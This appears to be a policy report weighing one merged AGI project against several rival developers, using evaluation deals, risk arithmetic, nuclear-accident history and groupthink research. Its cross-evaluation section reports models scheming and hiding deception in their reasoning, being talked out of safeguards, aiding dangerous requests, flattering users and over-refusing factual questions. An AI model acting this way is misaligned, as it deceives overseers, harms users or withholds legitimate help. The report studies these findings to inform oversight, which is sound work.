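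On 15 October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that the nonprofits would fund themselves.

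OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and one of the dismissed men said his former colleagues were now afraid to.

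### Which weaknesses a merger would cure

A merger would end the uneven regulation of developers. One project would have one set of tests, and the small number of qualified evaluators could concentrate on that project. The government could no longer punish one developer and spare another for the same fault. But it might not be willing to punish its only developer, particularly if the president had promised that the project would win.

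A merger would not make the rules binding. The companies and the White House chose to make the accord voluntary, and Congress could require the same audits of six companies as easily as of one. Congress could also fund evaluators through a levy on the industry, which would remove most of the conflict over who funds them. Public ownership would remove commercial conflicts like Accenture's, but government bodies face pressures of their own. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that in June administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its evaluations.

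Some oversight would disappear if the government ran the project itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover models on the European market, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission would therefore have little power over a secret American project that sold nothing in Europe.

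Illinois law requires independent audits of large frontier developers, which goes further than the accord. But under the US Constitution, a state generally can't regulate the federal government without Congress's consent. A merged private company that sold its models would still be subject to regulation by Illinois and the EU, neither of which answers to the president. Anyone who wants a single project to be accountable therefore has a good reason to prefer a licensed company to a government laboratory, even though the laboratory would be easier to secure.

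## One attempt or several: how errors add up

Even a good regulator will miss some mistakes, and the harm those mistakes do may depend on how many projects there are. An extra project could add another chance of disaster or of rescue. The economist Jack Hirshleifer named both situations in a 1983 study of goods that a whole community shares. In the weakest-link case, the worst effort determines the result for everyone. If every household on a low island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In the best-shot case, only the best effort matters, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit destroys it.

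AGI would be a weakest-link problem if a single misaligned superintelligence could overpower humanity no matter what other developers had built. It would be a best-shot problem if one sound project could protect everyone from the others' failures, perhaps by sharing a working alignment method or by using its own AI systems to detect and contain dangerous ones.

### Counting failures

Suppose each project has a 20 per cent chance of building a dangerously misaligned system, and the projects fail independently. The chance that at least one of five projects fails is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. Merging them into one project would therefore cut the risk from 67 to 20 per cent if one failure is enough to cause disaster (the weakest-link case), but raise it from 0.03 to 20 per cent if one success is enough to prevent disaster (the best-shot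 case).

If every laboratory uses training methods with the same hidden flaw, they all fail together. If failures always come from such flaws, both figures return to 20 per cent. The table also includes a middle case, with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that ruins every project. Without that flaw, each project still has an 11 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons, which keeps its total risk at 20 per cent.

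| | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one fails** | | | |
| Independent failures | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| Partly shared failures | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| Fully shared failures | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **All fail** | | | |
| Independent failures | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Partly shared failures | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Fully shared failures | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle case, the chance that all five projects fail is about 300 times what it would be if their failures were independent, while the chance that at least one fails drops only from 67 to 50 per cent. Shared flaws therefore reduce the chance that a successful project could make up for failed ones much more than they reduce the danger of having extra projects. Adding more projects would not bring the chance that all of them fail below 10 per cent unless some used methods without the flaw.

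AI developers probably have a lot in common, since they pre-train similar networks on similar data and researchers move between companies. When Chinese laboratories copy American methods, they also copy any flaws that nobody has noticed. A single project could make its attempts somewhat independent by assigning two teams to different methods, as long as its leaders let the teams disagree.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

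A disaster can also start with a deliberate decision by someone who means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each actor estimates the value of the step, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic actor decides for all of them.

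If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N actors judging independently does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, the step's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent with four actors and 58 per cent with five. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, so replacing greedy developers with public-spirited ones wouldn't solve the problem.

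A single project would solve this problem within one country, though a foreign project could still be the optimist. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which the tallest actor decides for everyone, and point out that it gives no protection against that actor's own errors. In the example, the tallest actor would still go ahead with the harmful step 16 per cent of the time. If the five actors instead went ahead only when a majority voted in favour, the chance would fall to 3 per cent. A government could use majority voting without a merger, by requiring a panel with experts from several developers to approve each dangerous training run. But if all the experts made the same error, the vote would be no better than one person's judgement.

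Actors who know about the curse can also compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where the true values vary as much as the errors, four actors get the best results if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. Developers in a race have little reason to be so careful, because a rival may go ahead anyway.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five actors can block a step whose true value is +1, someone will block it 58 per cent of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that any member of the technical staff can halt a training run would probably cause many false alarms in a large organisation, though the need for senior approval to prolong a halt would limit the delays.

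*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their proposed remedy, a norm against acting alone. This objection is strong where society can recover from a bad decision and learn from it, but weaker against a rule for training runs that could end in an AI takeover.

### Castle Bravo and the lithium story

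A single project avoids the curse, but its safety may depend entirely on one wrong technical assumption. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn relays an account in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was reportedly slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the main uncertainty was whether the scientists had chosen the right model of the physics.

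To show how easily bomb designers could choose the wrong one, he cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected 6 megatons and thought 8 was about the most the device could produce. It produced 15, or 2.5 times their best estimate. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says fallout spread over 7,000 square miles.

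The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons striking lithium-6 produce tritium, which takes part in the fusion reaction. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, not realising that fast neutrons would make it produce tritium too. Polborn repeats this explanation, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also gives the lithium fuel as the cause.

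Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. A scientist at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, got similar results using that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but say the real cause may never be fully understood.

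Knowledge of lithium-7 really was poor. A paper published on the day of the test gave an estimate for one reaction that makes tritium from lithium-7, and it was about a seventh of the modern figure. By July, Los Alamos had raised the estimate more than sixfold. If the lithium explanation had been right, a second laboratory using the same data could easily have made the same mistake.

Livermore opened in September 1952, about 18 months before the test. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) includes a photograph of Livermore's director, Herbert York, at the test site on 17 March with models of the devices in the series. Livermore therefore had people who could have understood the design, but it is unclear whether any of them checked Bravo's predicted yield. A check might not have helped, because the laboratories may have shared the faulty assumption.

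Livermore was also making errors. In April it tested a device in a shot called Koon, which produced only 0.11 megatons, much less than the designers had hoped. The result showed that another device planned for the series wouldn't work, so the task force running the tests cancelled that shot. Having two laboratories produced different designs and different mistakes, but the laboratories learned of the mistakes from test explosions, and an AGI developer might not survive the equivalent test.

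A mistake in the planning for fallout is better documented. Before Mike, a 10-megaton test in 1952, officials moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Instruments then recorded surprisingly little fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that, partly because of this result and partly to save money, the planners of the 1954 series decided to avoid evacuations if they could. After Bravo they had to evacuate three atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. One task force ran the tests for both laboratories, so the second team of designers did not bring a second safety plan. Two AI teams under the same management could have the same problem, even if they trained their models very differently.

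### When extra safeguards make things worse

After the September 2001 attacks, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

- An addition can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system, a problem he called common-mode error. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, for instance.
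- People may do less when they expect others to cover for them, which he called social shirking.
- People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

Added safeguards can cause failures. At the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor, a metal plate that engineers had installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing a partial meltdown.

Shirking matters most if AGI turns out to be a best-shot problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in laboratory experiments left the most work to others when one person's effort could be enough for everyone, and the least when the smallest contribution set the result. So developers may neglect alignment research most when a single success would save them all. But they would have to neglect it badly to cancel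 the benefit of having several projects. If failures were independent, each of five projects would need a 72 per cent chance of failing for all five to fail as often as one project with a 20 per cent chance. Shared flaws are a more serious problem because they can make all the projects fail together even if everyone works hard.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three reasons, including common-mode error. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

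None of this clearly favours a merger, because one project with several layers of oversight has the same weaknesses. Its board might approve a training run because the auditors raised no objection, while the auditors assumed the risk team had examined it. Having several overseers would help little unless they had separate information and duties.

### Whether one good project could save the rest

An exchange in the comments on Hadshar and Davidson's post is about which of Hirshleifer's cases AI resembles. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and a single misaligned system could be catastrophic if attacking is easier than defending.

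Davidson replied that one responsible laboratory could make everyone safer by sharing a working solution to alignment, proving by experiment that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or developing safe practices that are also commercially viable. The commenter thought the first, if it happened, would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson answered that a laboratory with an aligned AGI could also use it to investigate whether other systems were aligned. He expected one good project to save the rest at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but said this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

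Their disagreement is about the probability, w, that the failed projects cause a catastrophe even though at least one other project has succeeded. If each project independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, a single project carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With two projects, the risk is 4 per cent, the chance that both fail, plus w times 32 per cent, the chance that exactly one fails. With five, it is 0.03 per cent, the chance that all fail, plus w times 67 per cent, the chance that some but not all fail.

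| Value of w | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 23% | 40% |

Two projects are safer than one whenever w is below 50 per cent, whatever the failure rate. Five are safer than one only if w is below about 30 per cent. The second project provides most of the chance of rescue, while each further project improves that chance by less and adds another risk of disaster.

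Davidson later commented that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This fits a middling value of w, though he was also weighing the dangers of racing and of concentrated power. Polborn's model is a reason for caution, since two rivals may each take more risks than a lone developer would. If w is 30 per cent, two projects are no longer safer than one once competition raises each project's chance of failure from 20 to 28 per cent.

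## Groupthink and secrecy inside large technical programmes

A single project has no domestic rival to notice its mistakes, so it depends heavily on its own staff to raise doubts and its leaders to listen. Groupthink is the best-known theory of why capable people sometimes fail to do either. The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1971, and it is now more popular than the evidence justifies.

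### Janis's theory

Janis studied four American decisions that he considered fiascos: neglecting the defence of Pearl Harbor in 1941, invading North Korea in 1950, backing the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, and escalating the Vietnam War. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that members of a close-knit group under pressure can come to care more about agreeing than about being right.

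*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) describes how groupthink develops. It is most likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outside experts and lacks orderly ways to compare options, when its leader makes a preference known, and when its members are under stress and see little hope of finding anything better. The members then seek agreement for its own sake. They feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents and keep their doubts to themselves. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information.

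Janis expected groupthink to lead to bad decisions. According to an article in The Psychologist, he thought such a group would consider only a few options, ignore new information about the risks of the one it favoured, make little use of experts and prepare no contingency plan.

A national AGI project could easily meet all of Janis's conditions for groupthink. Its staff would share a mission and work behind security barriers, under a director with orders to win quickly.

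### How the theory has fared in tests

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from cases he already knew had gone badly, so independent tests are better evidence than his own examples. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies and a larger number of case studies. The evidence supports some of the theory's conditions much more strongly than others.

| Condition | Laboratory studies | Historical cases |
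|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | Weak, mixed or no effect | Does not predict groupthink |
| Leader who pushes a preferred answer | Fairly consistent support | Among the best predictors |
| No orderly procedure | Some support | Linked to groupthink, along with other organisational faults |
| Insulation from outsiders | One study, with mixed results | Among the best predictors |
| Members with similar views | Not tested | Among the best predictors |
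| Stress | Little effect in most studies | Does not predict groupthink |

Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition for groupthink, but a pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. There is better evidence that leadership matters. In one experiment, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, even though their members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups agreed with theirs.

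Insulation is the condition that matters most for a secret project, but there is very little laboratory evidence about it. In the only study Esser found, insulated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted. They also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he did not predict.

Turner and Pratkanis are more doubtful about the theory as a whole. They count fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Researchers rarely found the full set of symptoms, few experiments produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, and none confirmed the whole causal chain. Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory. More than a decade later, *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

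The evidence gives some reason to worry about a director who announces the answer before discussion starts, or a project with no orderly way to compare options, but much less reason to worry about team spirit.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

People can also ignore a danger without suppressing anyone's doubts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and called it the normalisation of deviance. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made it easier to accept the damage again, until they saw it as normal.

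Groupthink researchers studying the Challenger disaster have concentrated on the last day before the launch. That evening, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official investigation and found twice as many pointing to groupthink as against it. This is fairly weak evidence, because investigators who know that a decision ended in disaster will naturally focus on what went wrong.

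A determined critic might break up a false consensus at the final meeting, but would find it harder to overturn years of analyses explaining why a known fault was acceptable. An AI project could build up a similar record if its models often cheated on tests and nothing terrible followed.

### What secrecy adds

Secrecy makes either problem harder to correct because fewer qualified people know enough to object. Those who do know may also have more to lose, since someone who has spent years on classified work can't easily show it to another employer.

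Secrecy can also hide a danger by separating the people who hold the facts needed to recognise it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled an example from Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium plant. The Army had told the staff almost nothing about the material they were handling. Officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Physicists at Los Alamos knew that much less could start a chain reaction if it was dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons. They discovered the danger only when one of them visited Oak Ridge and saw how workers were handling the solutions. The Army then let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's engineers.

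### The warning from Ignalina

A warning about the Soviet RBMK, a large nuclear power reactor, reached more of the people who needed it but did not lead to a repair. Lowering the reactor's neutron-absorbing control rods should have slowed the chain reaction, but most rods had graphite attached below the absorber. When such a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorber arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the power.

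The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) includes a Soviet commission's account of who knew about this. Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4 in Ukraine, the reactor that exploded in 1986.

The start-up teams proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could raise fully. The programme's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised design changes, but never made them. The plants didn't adopt the operating limits he recommended either, and "apparently the matter was forgotten".

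His limits might not have been enough anyway. The rules required operators to keep a reserve of control equal to at least 15 rods in the core, but his proposal would have allowed only three to five. Research after the accident showed that with a reserve of seven rods, an emergency shutdown would have accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl 4 had raised nearly all the control rods during a test. The IAEA's advisory group doesn't know for certain what started the surge that destroyed the reactor, but thinks lowering the rods was probably decisive.

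Secrecy and poor communication explain only part of the Chernobyl accident. The plant's staff didn't know what had happened in a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, or why, because the organisations running the plants didn't share such information. But the warning about the control rods did reach other plants. According to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, many people seem to have believed that the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never occur. The regulator was also too weak to resist pressure to keep producing electricity.

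The Soviet experts who presented the Chernobyl accident at a conference in Vienna in August 1986 blamed the operators and did not mention the fault in the control rods. They did release data that foreign analysts hadn't seen before, and outsiders then found the fault fairly quickly. Some couldn't reproduce the power surge in their calculations, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest the rod fault publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

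### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project took a much less likely danger more seriously. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton. Polborn quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity.

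Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was convinced that a nuclear bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere, but others were less sure. Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski's work settled it.

In August 1946, 13 months after the first bomb test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a full analysis of whether fusion between nitrogen nuclei could release energy faster than the hot air would lose it as radiation. It's unclear how closely their analysis follows the wartime calculations. Nobody had measured how readily these nuclei react, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.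 Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that reaching such temperatures would take much larger bombs than those then under consideration. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Nobody outside the project could realistically have checked the wartime work before the first test. Much of the physics was well known, but an outsider would have had to know that the United States was building a bomb and roughly how hot it would get. In March 1946, when the bomb was no longer secret, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about a planned underwater test. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that the case for taking even a slight risk looked very weak to an outsider. Bethe published a short article on the question that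 month, but the full analysis came later and was classified. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a more detailed study, concluding that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

A secret project can therefore examine its own worst risk, and the scientists seem to have got the right answer. They had a strong reason to be careful, since they would have died too, and senior physicists could take the problem straight to the leadership. They could also allow for what they didn't know by assuming the worst plausible reaction rate. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate a limit on what a misaligned system might do.

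### Building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published the essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He expects that the first company to build AGI would by default hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest system could do. They would have to find and fix any misalignment without help from most of the world's experts. Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy would give a few people enormous power over everyone else.

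He was writing mainly about companies, which can be very insular. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and the company abandoned the practice after it became public. A government project could punish disclosure more severely, because people who reveal classified information can go to prison.

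One objection to openness is that it helps rivals and thieves. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese laboratories gain by following American work, publishing methods could eliminate the lead that a project needs in order to pause. This is a good argument for keeping model weights and training methods secret, but a much weaker one for hiding safety incidents or alignment test results, because rivals would find it harder to use these to build a better model.

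Secrecy and openness would still conflict to some extent. Even announcing that AGI exists would show rivals that it's possible, and might alarm a foreign government. Outsiders also can't judge whether a project has fixed a fault unless they know how the system works. The project could publish its main safety findings and give the technical details to a larger group of outside experts with security clearance.

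### Do the remedies work?

Making people answer personally for a decision may help prevent groupthink. Esser describes an experiment in which people played prison administrators dealing with a riot. Those who expected to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made better, less risky decisions, though only one person judged the quality. In a later experiment, accountability had similar effects on influence among men but not women. The researchers argued that accountability should help groups that fear failure, but not groups that are overconfident of great success. A project that expects to win the race to AGI could easily be overconfident.

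There is also some evidence that orderly procedures help prevent groupthink. One case study concluded that the jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's drug-trafficking trial met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but avoided it, mainly because it worked methodically.

The evidence for appointed critics is mixed. Janis recommended giving someone the job of arguing against the group's plan. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups with such a critic made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who actually disagreed prompted more and better solutions than someone assigned to disagree. An AGI project would probably do better to recruit people who already doubt its plans.

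A dissent channel like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could bring out doubts people already have. Clark McCauley's reanalysis of Janis's cases, which Esser summarises, suggests that this would help only some groups. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, advisers publicly accepted views they privately doubted. In four other cases, members had come to share the group's view, so a confidential channel might have received no reports.

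Parallel teams could preserve more disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows which will work, and letting teams merge if one direction looks especially promising. This is sensible, but she offers no evidence that it prevents conformity, and merging too early would undo the benefit. A fault may also go uncorrected even when two teams find it. Engineers starting up two RBMK reactors measured the same dangerous effect at about the same time, and the programme still didn't correct it.

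Cleared outside reviewers could replace some of the critics that secrecy removes. The IAEA's advisory group thought that independent review would "surely" have revealed the RBMK's design faults. But people in the programme already knew about the problem with the control rods and had a list of possible repairs. The programme lacked an independent body with the power to restrict how the reactors ran until they were repaired. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers on the Fermi 1 reactor also lacked that kind of power.

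Reviewers of an AGI project would therefore need to see the original test results and be able to block the next training run until the project had answered their objections. They and any dissenting staff would need protection from losing their clearances.

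## Rival developers as checks on each other

Rival developers have the skill to understand a frontier model and a reason to look for its faults, both of which an outside reviewer needs. They can test each other's systems, show what level of safety is achievable, publish safety research to win trust, and hire people who leave a competitor in protest. Forethought considers the loss of rivals a disadvantage of a single project, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, including hidden control of a model. How much would be lost depends on how well rivals do these things now and whether anyone else could do them instead.

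### What a regulator learns by comparing firms

Regulators often set a monopoly's price to cover its costs. If the firm becomes more efficient, they lower the price, so the firm gains little by trying. Regulators also can't easily tell whether high costs are unavoidable. For industries with several similar firms, *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes solving this by basing each firm's price on the others' costs.

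Suppose one water company spends $100 per household and four similar companies spend $90 on average. The regulator pays the first company $90, so it loses $10 per household. If it cuts its costs to $85, it still receives $90 and keeps $5. The same cut would earn it nothing if the price followed its own costs. The companies needn't be identical, as long as the regulator can see how they differ and allow for it. Shleifer pointed out that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, already paid hospitals in a similar way, with a fixed amount for each type of diagnosis.

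An AI regulator could make the same kind of comparison for safety. Suppose a developer's model helps with 20 per cent of the dangerous requests in a standard test, and the developer claims that nobody could do better without making the model useless. If a competitor's equally capable model helps with only 2 per cent, the regulator knows the claim is false. The overseer of a single project might have no way to check such a claim.

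The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a rough version of such a comparison, though it carries no penalties. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it worked with various outside testers.

Comparing firms with each other doesn't help when they all get worse together. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Someone who judged each company only against the others might have seen nothing unusual, so a regulator also needs some fixed standards.

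After an American merger, the overseer could still compare the project with foreign developers. But France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek both received failing grades in the index, so the project could beat them without being very safe. The overseer could also compare teams inside the project if they did the same job, such as two teams that each train and test whole models. Comparing a training team with a safety team wouldn't be useful. Similarly, China's government can rank its provinces by economic growth because each runs a fairly complete economy, but Soviet planners would have learned much less by comparing the steel ministry with the mining ministry.

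### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
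| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main strength | o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models on most tests | Claude kept to its instructions when users tried to override them |
| Main weakness | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with dangerous requests | Claude was easier than o3 and o4-mini to talk out of its safeguards |
| Other findings | All except o3 struggled with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users | Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

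Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no severely misaligned model, but saw worrying behaviour from every model they tested, including Anthropic's own. When OpenAI's models helped with serious misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks, a simple request was usually enough. Some models, most often GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also encouraged simulated users who appeared to be delusional.

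OpenAI (2025) ran 13 scenarios designed to tempt models into scheming, such as lying about an impossible task, and repeated each one 100 times. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models schemed at similar rates overall. But when o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this explicitly in its reasoning, while Opus 4's reasoning often didn't reveal its deception. Developers read this reasoning to catch deception, and a company that studied only its own models could easily miss how much harder deception is to spot in some models' reasoning than in others'.

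There is less evidence that either company found a serious fault the other didn't know about. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. The new findings came mainly from scenarios outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders or start making spiritual pronouncements in a very long conversation. Anthropic said the exercise had taught it about limitations in its own models, but didn't name any it hadn't known about. The models were already on sale, which had given their makers and millions of users time to find the obvious faults.

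The tests were less informative because Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Its testing software, built for Claude, also probably caused the clear tool-use errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have been poor at finding Claude's particular weaknesses. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, so a regulator who wanted to judge one developer against another would need a common set of tests that no developer had designed around its own models.

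Anthropic revoked the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

### Attempts at a second round

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to testing each other's models again. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company access to the other's commercial models and have it promise not to keep the data. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, in *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, adds that the proposal excluded unreleased models.

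Accounts conflict on what happened to the deal. Rai describes continuing negotiations, while 聯合新聞網 places the talks earlier in the year and says it was unclear whether the companies had finalised anything. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's claim that they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage. None describes a completed second round. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

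Elon Musk, who owns xAI through SpaceX, went further that month and proposed that the large American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He said his rivals had not accepted. Testing before release would be better than testing models already on sale, but, as Apollo Research has argued, it may come too late to catch behaviour that arose earlier in development.

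Ehsan gives several plausible reasons for a company to refuse testing by a rival. The rival would learn the model's weaknesses and might use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from the rival would also be damaging evidence in a lawsuit if the company released the model anyway and it caused harm. Musk called this potential liability "enormous". Companies can avoid that risk by not volunteering, so a law may have to require everyone to take part. Even then, two dominant companies that certified each other might mainly keep out smaller competitors.

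The threat of a lawsuit would also make a rival's warning hard to ignore. A government project would face less of that threat, because American law makes it difficult to sue the federal government over policy decisions.

### Research, reputation and people who leave

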